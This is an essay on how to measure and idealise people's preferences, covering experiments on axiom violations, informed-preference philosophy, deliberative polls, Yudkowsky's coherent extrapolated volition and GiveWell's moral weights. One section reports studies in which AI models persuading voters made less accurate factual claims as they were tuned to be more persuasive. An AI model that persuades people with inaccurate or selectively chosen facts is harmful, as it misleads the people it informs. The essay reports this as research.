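One kind of inconsistency did not become rarer. In 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, the students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. Anticipated regret is a plausible reason, because someone who has given up a guaranteed income may see a later loss differently. Benjamin and colleagues had split the independence axiom into six simpler rules. This inconsistency violates one of them, and violations of the other five fell substantially. Some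 people who side with Allais may therefore object to only one part of independence.

The revisions may not all have been corrections of mistakes. When students changed an answer, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, but 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Their answers also became far more consistent within each session. If they had been uncovering settled preferences, their final answers should have matched much better than their first ones across the two sessions, which were weeks apart. The match rose only from 68% to 72%, or from 73% to 78% among students who saw the same sums of money both times.

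### Asking people which axioms they accept

Knowing whether a person wanted to follow an axiom helps us judge whether violating it was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, about six axioms. For each axiom, participants could let it make a choice for them or make the choice themselves, and the result could determine their pay. They answered the same question about six "control axioms" that prescribe the opposite, such as preferring C to A after preferring A to B and B to C. Participants who liked any rule a researcher showed them would have selected these too. On average, participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10% of the time.

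They then chose between lotteries picked to provoke violations. Participants who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Finally, participants who had broken an axiom they wanted to follow saw the axiom and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing.

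| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick p from p, q and r, pick p from p and q | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you prefer p to q and q to r, prefer p to r | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
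| Stochastic dominance | Prefer p if it gives a better chance of exceeding any given sum | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Keep your preference when a part the lotteries share is replaced | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

The last three columns show shares of the violations and omit a few that participants handled in other ways. Across all 468 violations, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations can be mistakes by people's own standards, but they do not conclude that violations generally are.

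The results for the control axioms are a reason for some caution even about the 47%. When participants resolved a conflict with a control axiom they had selected, they changed their lottery choices 36% of the time, even though the axiom was perverse, compared with 79% for the real axioms. The difference is large, but some people apparently change their choices to fit whatever rule they have picked. Others may use an axiom to settle close calls. One participant said the choices they switched were the ones that had troubled them most to begin with.

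A follow-up with 500 people online looked only at independence. Three quarters selected it and one quarter selected its opposite, but people who broke either rule changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If thinking harder simply led people to follow independence, the more reflective participants should have favoured it more, not less.

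### Two of six axioms

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. The original analysis had pooled the axioms and treated every violation as independent evidence, so people who broke many axioms counted for more. The new analysis gave equal weight to each person who had broken a given axiom, and compared how often people changed their choices to fit the axiom with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the six axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

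It is too early to conclude that people do not see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. Participants changed their choices to fit the consistency axiom in 79% of violations, the highest rate. But hardly anyone had selected the opposite axiom, which served as the control, so the comparison used only seven violations of it. The comparison for branch independence used only eight. The evidence that people do not see violations as mistakes is stronger for independence, because the larger online study also found no difference.

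Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives, one of the two that passed the test. This time 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite. People who broke the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the opposite rule, so most violations went uncorrected. The effect is real, but much smaller than in the laboratory data, where people changed their choices to fit the axiom in about 71% of cases.

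The experimenters also faced the problem of the resident's cycle. In the original design, one choice between two lotteries could conflict with several choices among three. A participant could restore consistency by changing either the single choice or all the others, so it was hard to tell which had been the mistake. The new experiment avoided this by using slightly different lotteries in each comparison.

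Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might correct some violations and not others. One is that independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance are harder to understand because they involve mixtures of lotteries, so people may not see the error even when someone points it out. The other is that people who break independence are rejecting it. A clearer presentation should help people who are confused but make no difference to people who disagree. The Cornell results suggest that both explanations are partly right, because violations became rarer for most of the simple rules that make up independence, but not for the one connected with regret.

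### Mistaken or intentional

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, wanted to give people a fair chance to reject an axiom. They chose lotteries for which a person might have a reason to break it, such as these two:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

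Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and lottery 2 has only a 38% chance, so stochastic dominance requires choosing lottery 1. But in the last column, someone who chose lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that lottery 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller sums, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated lottery. The axiom as stated covers only the money, so whether they made a mistake depends partly on whether regret also counts as an outcome.

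The main results come from 237 people in Bonn, who considered four axioms. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it. They called it intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 person-axiom pairs fitted one of these definitions, and 70% of those were intentional. In most of the rest, the person had never broken the axiom.

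This seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding, but the experiments differed in several ways. The Bonn experiment had no control axioms, which critics suspected of making the real ones look good by comparison. All participants could revise their answers, including those who had never endorsed the axiom. They reviewed all their choices about an axiom together instead of one conflict at a time. Most saw the lotteries in a format that showed what each lottery would pay on the same draw.

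Two of these differences can be checked against the data. The format mattered little. When another 112 people saw the lotteries in the Ohio format, nobody broke stochastic dominance, but the intentional share for the other axioms stayed between 71% and 87%. Who counts mattered a great deal:

| Axiom | Intentional share, all participants | Intentional share, only those who first endorsed the axiom |
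|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

This is because people kept their original opinion of an axiom about 90% of the time, so those who initially rejected it could rarely end up in the "mistake" group. Leaving them out, as the Ohio experiment did, lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points. Both ways of counting are valid, but leaving them out narrows the question to whether people who accept an axiom regard their violations as mistakes.

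This probably explains much of the clash, but not all. Among Bonn participants who had endorsed transitivity, mistakes only slightly outnumbered intentional violations, whereas participants in Ohio changed their choices 13 times as often as they dropped the axiom. The control axioms may explain some of the rest. Average endorsement was 85% in Ohio and 61% in Bonn, where people saw only real axioms. But nobody has run the same experiment with and without control axioms, and the Ohio and Bonn experiments also used different lotteries and instructions.

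"Intentional" may also be too strong a word for some of the Bonn participants. Someone who declined an axiom, broke it and then clicked through the revision screens without thinking would count as an intentional violator. In 29% of the intentional cases, people had changed their opinion of the axiom, which suggests they were paying attention, but the other 71% are harder to interpret.

Many people seem to regard intransitive choices as mistakes, and at least a sizeable minority seem to knowingly reject the rule that Savage and Allais argued about. Whether to accept that rule is a value commitment, since people on both sides still have reasons for their position after the rule has been clearly explained.

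### Consistent answers from an arbitrary number

People's preferences can also satisfy every axiom and still depend on an accident. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published experiments on what they called coherent arbitrariness. In one, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They first said whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay for it.

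Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. The irrelevant number moved all the valuations up or down but left their order sensible. Showing these students their own answers would not have revealed the problem, because the answers did not conflict. It showed only when the researchers compared people who had started from different numbers.

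Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Sangsuk Yoon, Nathan Fong and Angelika Dimoka (2019) combined earlier studies with new ones and concluded that irrelevant numbers generally affect what people will pay. The effect is probably real, but a threefold difference in price is more than one should expect.

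Even a modest effect matters for weights like GiveWell's. Suppose the first figure in a survey raises every amount people say they would pay to avoid illness or death. Their ranking of the health benefits would stay the same, but all the benefits would gain weight against extra income. A charity that relied on the answers might then move money from one kind of programme to another. If nothing else about the respondents favours the higher or the lower amounts, asking them to be more consistent can't show which amounts are right.

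### Showing people the conflict

Someone who needs a person's preferences and finds that they conflict can borrow the better features of these experiments:

1. State the axiom, and check that the choices still break it when the person describes the options in their own words.
2. Show the conflicting choices together, in neutral language, and mix in some that do not conflict.
3. Offer every repair, along with "these are equally good", "I don't know" and "I want to keep my answers".
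4. Ask for a reason, and record a refusal as an answer.
5. Ask again a few weeks later, with the options in a different order and, if the question involves amounts, with a different starting figure.

For the resident with the cycle, the council would list all three reversals. If the resident chooses the same one both times and says the original answer was a slip, the council can reasonably treat that answer as a mistake. If the resident finds the three measures equally good, any order is acceptable, and the council can use other residents' preferences to choose one.

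A resident who keeps the cycle might explain that cameras feel intrusive compared with a lower limit, but that the intrusion hardly matters when the alternative is a crossing that would take years to build. In that case, the council may have left privacy or delay off its list of outcomes. If the resident accepts transitivity in general and still won't change any of the three answers, the council should record both facts, because it has no basis for deciding which one the resident really means.

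Many people will need the "I don't know" option. When the Cornell students declined to rank the options in a cycle, they said 46% of the time that they did not know which they preferred, and only 15% of the time that the options were equally good. Forcing them to rank the options would have produced consistent data about preferences they may not have had.

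## What people would want if they knew more

A resident who can't say which road safety measure they prefer may lack some facts, such as how long a crossing would take to build or what the council would do with speed camera footage. An informed preference is what a person would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned soundly about them. Officials appeal to informed preferences when they say residents would support a scheme if they understood it. Whether anyone can check that claim depends on what counts as understanding the scheme.

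### The better-informed self

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts at suitable moments, and irrational if it would fade. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that it leaves out much of what real therapists use, including the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and relaxation. Brandt worried that any of these could bring in somebody else's values.

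Some desires persist even when a person knows all the relevant facts. A drinker who has lost a job and a family, and knows exactly why, may want a drink as much as ever. Brandt accepted that such desires count as rational, which Sennett considers a serious mistake. The result is less strange if "rational" means only that the desire doesn't depend on ignorance. But then calling the desire rational doesn't show that satisfying it would be good for the drinker.

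In the 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton defines what is good for a person, A, in terms of A+, a version of A who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors in choosing means to ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. Railton doesn't use A+'s own wants because they may not suit A. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but A may badly need some.

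In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make that worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's condition, not because Lonnie-Plus would advise them. Those facts also explain the advice, so a doctor could reach the same answer without imagining Lonnie-Plus.

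The case is easy because Lonnie already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it. Zhuang (2025) turns to things that are good for someone for their own sake, and argues that for these, Railton's account either has no authority over the person or becomes circular.

### Objections to the ideal adviser

David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would correct the desires first. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, but if desires determine what is good, there would seem to be nothing to correct. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. Someone running an ice cream tasting would vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates, without believing that there is a correct favourite apart from what the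 tasters like.

This seems a good answer for ice cream, since trying one flavour doesn't change how people taste the next. Whole lives are different. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person has to be sensitive to appreciate the first and insensitive to appreciate the second. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might not have a settled enough character to prefer either.

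Sobel had raised a similar objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). If the adviser lives the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones change how the later ones feel. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, they still have to weigh judgments made from conflicting points of view.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin also points out that the objection applies only to *full* information. If "informed" means knowing as much as the person is capable of knowing, nobody has to combine every possible life in one mind. This is probably the best reply for a council, which only wants to know what residents would think after learning about crossings and cameras. But different amounts of information may produce different preferences, so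 somebody has to decide how much is enough.

Even a coherent informed self may be too unlike the person to have any authority over them. In Norlin's summary of Rosati, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants them to. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of a labourer whose informed self has learned to love proving theorems.

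Railton's adviser is supposed to allow for such differences, but Shemmer asks by what standard. An adviser who wants leisure for itself and hard work for the labourer may merely be spiteful. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The actual person can know all about the conversion and still reasonably decline to follow.

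One reply, from the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is to count personal ideals among a person's motives. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes to be kinder then has a reason of their own to listen to an empathetic adviser. The reply doesn't help with someone who has no such wish. Norlin notes that whether real people would care what their informed selves wanted is an empirical question.

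### Two orders, two preferences

Evidence can settle more about people's informed preferences once someone has written down an idealisation procedure, meaning the exact steps that turn an actual preference into an informed one. The procedure has to state which facts the person learns, from whom, in what order and with how much time to think. Which procedure to use is not a factual question, but what a particular resident would prefer after going through it is. The answer may only be a probability, such as a 70% chance of preferring cameras.

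The choice of procedure would matter little if every reasonable procedure gave the same result. Railton hoped to predict the effect of complete knowledge by adding up the effects of many small changes in belief. He conceded that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he called a big "if".

An ideal reasoner reaches the same beliefs about facts whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose a resident thinks a lower speed limit is as likely to save lives as not. One study's result is four times as likely if the limit saves lives as if it doesn't, and another's is half as likely. The odds that the limit saves lives become 1 × 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, whichever study the resident reads first.

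Weights need not behave like this. In the original example, the lower speed limit is better if a life counts for more than 500,000 hours of travel. Suppose a resident starts at that figure and accepts the estimates of deaths and delay. The resident then hears from parents whose child died on the road, and from drivers who get home too late to see their children awake. The first account changes the resident's weight by 40%, but the second changes it by only 20% because the resident compares it with the first. These numbers are invented.

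| | Parents first | Drivers first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 500,000 hours | 500,000 hours |
| After the first account | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| After the second account | 560,000 | 360,000 |
| Preferred limit | 30 mph | 40 mph |

The resident ends up with the same information in either order, and neither order is unreasonable. Using both orders still requires choosing how to combine the results. Averaging the two final weights gives 460,000 hours, which favours 40 mph, but counting how many orders favour each limit gives a tie.

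### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) tries to specify a procedure for an extremely powerful AI to follow. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request but hardly help him. Yudkowsky extends this idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be and had developed further together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

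Yudkowsky describes three ways in which the result can be unreliable:

- Spread is unpredictability. The resident in the table has it, because the final preference depends on who speaks first.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. It should also need much more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Yudkowsky recommends a stricter limit for people helping their friends, who should stop extrapolating once the friend would no longer readily agree.

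Someone still has to define the calculation. Yudkowsky concedes that calling a process "extrapolation" guarantees nothing, since a programmer could replace a person with a potted plant, interpret its leaves, and call that extrapolation. The proposal takes into account how people would want to be extrapolated, but the AI needs some initial method for finding that out.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, admits that even "know more" seems value-laden, and advises against trying the idea on a first advanced AI. It recommends rethinking the procedure if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing. But it warns against rethinking it repeatedly, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

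A 2023 note by Yudkowsky on the same page describes a problem Thomas Cederborg found with one way to combine people's wishes, in which their representatives bargain and a randomly chosen dictator decides if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that suffering is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. With no agreement, the other 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. A different starting point for the bargaining would remove that power without changing what anyone wants.

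### Choosing which self to trust

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can't leave the choice of procedure entirely to their informed selves. A novel could contain no falsehoods but reliably turn its readers into egoists. For an altruist who learns that it would do the same to them, reading it might correct a mistake or might amount to brainwashing. Afterwards, they would be sure that it had corrected a mistake, even if it had brainwashed them.

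More facts would not settle whether the altruist's idealisation should include reading the novel, because the altruist can already predict exactly what effect it will have. The altruist's present views about how to reflect would not settle it either, because they may conflict with one another and the altruist may later have good reason to revise them. Asking what the altruist would think of the novel once idealised is circular, because the answer depends on whether idealisation includes reading it. A procedure is no safer because the people who emerge from it approve of it, since a skilled brainwasher could also make people approve of what was done to them. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give to their hypothetical selves.

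A cautious person can proceed in small steps, first getting some sleep, then checking the facts, then taking a month to think. After each step, they are slightly better placed to decide whether to take the next. This is sensible for the early steps, but it gives less guidance when two possible next steps lead to different values. Carlsmith also allows that many procedures may agree on a good deal, and where they do, nobody has to choose between them.

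### Deliberative polls

The most thorough attempts to observe informed preferences are deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised. Organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend to discuss the issues in moderated small groups and question competing experts. Then they ask the original questions again. Participants answer privately and don't have to reach a group decision.

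In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell report on about 300 people who met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. After the discussions, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. Whether prison reduces crime is a factual question, so the drop does not by itself show that anyone's values changed.

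Comparing the same people's views before and after deliberation can't rule out the effect of that week's news, so Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn (2021) used a control group in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* More than 500 American voters met in Texas in 2019, while a separate group answered the same questions without attending. Among Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats who attended became less keen on some expensive new programmes. There were no comparable changes in the control group.

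The control group makes it likely that the event caused the changes, but it can't isolate the effect of the information, because participants also met political opponents, followed a moderator and knew that researchers were watching. An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) separated some of these influences. Half the participants discussed airport expansion before the sharing of tax revenue between towns, and the other half did the reverse, so halfway through, each group served as a control for the topic it had not yet discussed. Discussion changed opinions only slightly on the airport, which local people had argued about for years, and much more on revenue sharing, which few had thought about. A poll on an unfamiliar issue may therefore help people form preferences as much as it informs preferences they already have.

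### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

It is cheaper to estimate what people would think if they knew more. Larry Bartels did this for six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). The method works in three steps:

1. Measure how well informed each respondent is. Bartels used interviewers' ratings.
2. Estimate how characteristics such as age, income and religion relate to voting at each level of information.
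3. Recalculate everyone's vote as if they were at the top level, leaving their other characteristics unchanged.

Suppose 60% of poorly informed renters support a tax, but only 40% of well-informed renters do. If three quarters of renters are poorly informed, actual support among renters is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. The estimate of their support if they were all well informed is 40%.

Bartels found that individuals' probabilities of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points on average from what he estimated they would be if those voters were fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy questions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998).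 Public opinion looked more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed.

These estimates assume that a renter who learned more would come to think like renters who already know more. But people who follow politics may also be more trusting, more curious or more attached to a party, and a survey may not measure all of these traits. Mettler and Mondak's finding that knowledgeable people made almost as many partisan errors as less knowledgeable people also casts doubt on the assumption. The estimates are better evidence of what well-informed people of a similar background think than of what a particular person would think after learning more.

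### Correcting a single fact

Randomised experiments avoid that problem, because researchers choose at random who learns the fact. Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, gave randomly chosen Americans customised information about income inequality and taxes. The information made them much more likely to see inequality as a serious problem but barely changed the taxes and benefits they wanted. Learning how few estates pay the estate tax, however, roughly doubled support for it.

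Results on immigration are similar. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, report seven experiments over 11 years. Americans greatly overestimated how many immigrants live in the country. Giving them the right figure improved their estimates but did little to change their attitudes. Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, changed attitudes more by also giving people other facts about immigrants, such as how many were unemployed or in prison.

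A fact should change a preference only if the preference depended on it. Someone who objects to the estate tax because they expect their own family to pay it has a reason to reconsider on learning that almost nobody does. But the number of immigrants is irrelevant to someone who worries about immigrants' effect on crime. Even a relevant fact won't change a preference if it leaves the person on the same side of the threshold at which they would switch. For example, a resident who would accept up to two million extra hours of travel to save a life will favour the lower speed limit whether it adds 500,000 or 700,000 hours per life saved.

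So a small effect does not prove that a disagreement is about values. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute part of their result to low trust in government. A person may think inequality is terrible and still oppose a programme because they expect officials to waste the money. Their preference then depends on another factual question that the experiment did not address.

### AI as informer and as predictor

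A chatbot can answer each person's own questions, which a leaflet can't. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had an AI model talk with over 2,000 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Since the theories were factual claims, outside evidence could show whether people's beliefs had become more accurate.

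Political preferences offer no such check. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that advocated one candidate or the other in a national election. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, and moved people in either direction. Two voters could therefore both become better informed and still end up further apart, depending on which candidate the researchers had told each voter's model to support.

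Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A person who feels better informed after such a conversation may therefore have picked up new errors. Even if every claim were checked, whoever supplies the facts could still steer people by choosing which true ones to mention. For example, a council could tell residents about every crash on the road and never mention the ambulance delays.

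Other researchers use AI to predict people's answers without giving them more information first. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own when asked again two weeks later. But *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025), found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between people's answers and those of their simulated "twins" across 19 studies. Newer models may do better.

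Both projects predicted what people think now. Predicting what they would think after learning more is harder, and overall accuracy can be misleading. If 80% of participants in a deliberative poll keep their original answer, a model that always predicts no change is right 80% of the time but identifies none of the people who change their minds. A fair test would record the model's predictions before the poll and score them separately for people who changed their minds and people who did not. Without such a test, a claim that residents would support a scheme on reflection is a guess, and the people who built or instructed the model may have influenced it.

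### What to record

Anyone who claims that a preference is informed should write down enough for someone else to repeat the procedure and to object to it:

- the question, and each person's answer before learning anything;
- the facts they received, who chose them, and which facts the organisers left out;
- the order, the format and the time allowed, along with anything else that happened, such as group discussion;
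- what a comparison group answered, and whether participants' new answers lasted;
- the results with the order reversed, and with an informer who favours the other side;
- whether people actually went through the procedure or someone predicted the outcome, and how well earlier predictions of that kind turned out;
- whether participants themselves regard the procedure as a fair way to make up their minds.

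Railton warned that giving people information may disturb the preferences an observer wants to measure, just as asking about them can. The comparison group helps with this if its members answer the same questions at the same times.

Suppose the council follows this advice with 400 residents. It could report that support for cameras rose from 45% to 61% among those who heard from bereaved parents first, rose to 52% among those who heard from drivers first, and stayed at 45% among those who heard from neither. Residents could then see that information raised support in both groups, and that who spoke first made a 9-point difference.

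## Settling the parts that evidence leaves open

Even when residents know all the facts about crossings and cameras, the town council still has to choose the units on its signs and decide how many hours of travel time count as much as one life. Evidence will not settle either choice, but the two need different treatment. The choice between miles and kilometres is pure convention, so the council could leave it to a clerk or toss a coin, as long as it tells everyone the result and sticks to it.

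The weight is a value commitment. Residents have reasons to object to any particular figure, and choosing one by coin toss would give them no reason to accept it. Whoever sets the weight needs the right to set it for everyone else, and people disagree about whether that right comes from expertise, winning an election, paying the bill or living with the result.

### Why silly rules can be useful

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) give a reason to be careful about dropping a conventional rule, even though its content is arbitrary. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, they call a rule important if one person's obedience directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it does not. Most dress codes are silly in this sense. Keeping left is an important rule, despite its arbitrary content, because a driver who ignores it endangers other people.

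Their main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and smoke both the feathers and the wood. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, killing most of their game with shotguns. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

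Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to show how such rules might be useful. Group members meet in pairs, where one is the potential victim of an outsider who can break a rule and the other is a bystander. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher, someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and nobody knows the exact share. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but both members still learn whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount at every meeting by showing that they are ready to punish. Anyone can leave the group, and those who leave do not return.

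Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers, but an upheaval has left everyone unsure of the share. In the model, a member's belief might then be as weak as if they had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate from 60% to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the member may leave a group that was worth staying in. If nine out of ten meetings involve silly rules, the member sees ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise take to see one. If six of them are punishers and four are not, the estimate is 7.2/12, or 60%, and on average only one of the ten meetings put the member at risk of a loss.

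In simulations of this situation where silly rules placed little burden on members, about 75% of the groups with the most silly rules survived for 250 time steps, keeping about 50 of their 100 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often and lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, membership left people worse off, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members already had a good idea of the share of punishers, silly rules were a burden with no benefit, and the more burdensome ones made groups shrink or collapse.

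These results show that silly rules could help a group, but they don't show that the Awá's rules about arrows do. The simulated members are also very simple, since each one either always punishes or never does. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) instead uses agents that learn when to punish and when to comply, and reports that silly rules help them learn stable enforcement.

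A council that wants to abolish a pointless-looking rule should therefore ask a factual subquestion, whether people rely on the rule as a sign that other rules still hold. It should also ask what the rule means to those who follow it. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, so they would probably still have reasons to use dark ones even if everyone else switched. For them the rule is a value commitment, and an outsider who considers it silly is not entitled to change it.

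### Who chose GiveWell's weights

GiveWell, the charity evaluator discussed earlier, has tried several ways of settling a value commitment. In 2008 it left the main judgments to individual donors and looked for charities that did well under several definitions of value. By 2017 every staff member could propose weights, and GiveWell combined them. Some staff considered grief or the age at which a child becomes a person, and some consulted philosophers or studies of what people pay to avoid risks. This process produced the early 2019 weights of 48 for averting a child's death and 85 for averting an adult's. The staff understood the calculations well but knew little about the lives of the people the money was meant to help. The weights also changed when staff joined or left.

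GiveWell then paid IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, interviewers asked respondents what they would pay to reduce their own and their children's risk of dying, and asked them to choose between programmes as if deciding for their community. IDinsight's central estimates for the value of averting a death were $40,721 for someone aged five or over and $65,906 for a younger child, which were 1.7 and 4.9 times the staff medians. Many respondents said that any child might go on to achieve a great deal, or that no sum of money is worth a life.

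Multiplying the staff weights by these figures would give about 235 for a young child and 145 for an adult. GiveWell changed its weights in response to the survey, but it decided the size of the change itself, combining the survey with its earlier work and settling on 100 for each.

In 2020 GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, but not to compare deaths with income. It used their answers to replace the flat figure of 100 with a curve that starts at 84 for a newborn, peaks at 134 for children aged five to nine and falls to 12 for people over 80. The donors were easy to reach and could distinguish between ages more finely than the survey had. But they were not a diverse group, and they also knew little about the recipients' lives.

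People in Ghana and Kenya helped decide how to weigh a life against income, while donors had most of the say over how to weigh a newborn's life against a five-year-old's. The donors are paying, which is a good reason to let them choose which charity to support, but a weaker reason to let them decide how to weigh the deaths of other people's children.

### People who refuse to trade lives for money

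In the 2019 survey, about 38% of respondents always chose the programme that saved children's lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. GiveWell (2025), in *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots*, says that how it handles these responses greatly affects its weights. To see why, suppose three respondents accept the trade at 20, 50 and 100 units per life, and two refuse it at any number.

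| How the analyst treats the two refusals | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out and takes the median | 50 |
| Counts them as higher than any number and takes the median | 100 |
| Counts them as infinite and takes the mean | Infinite |

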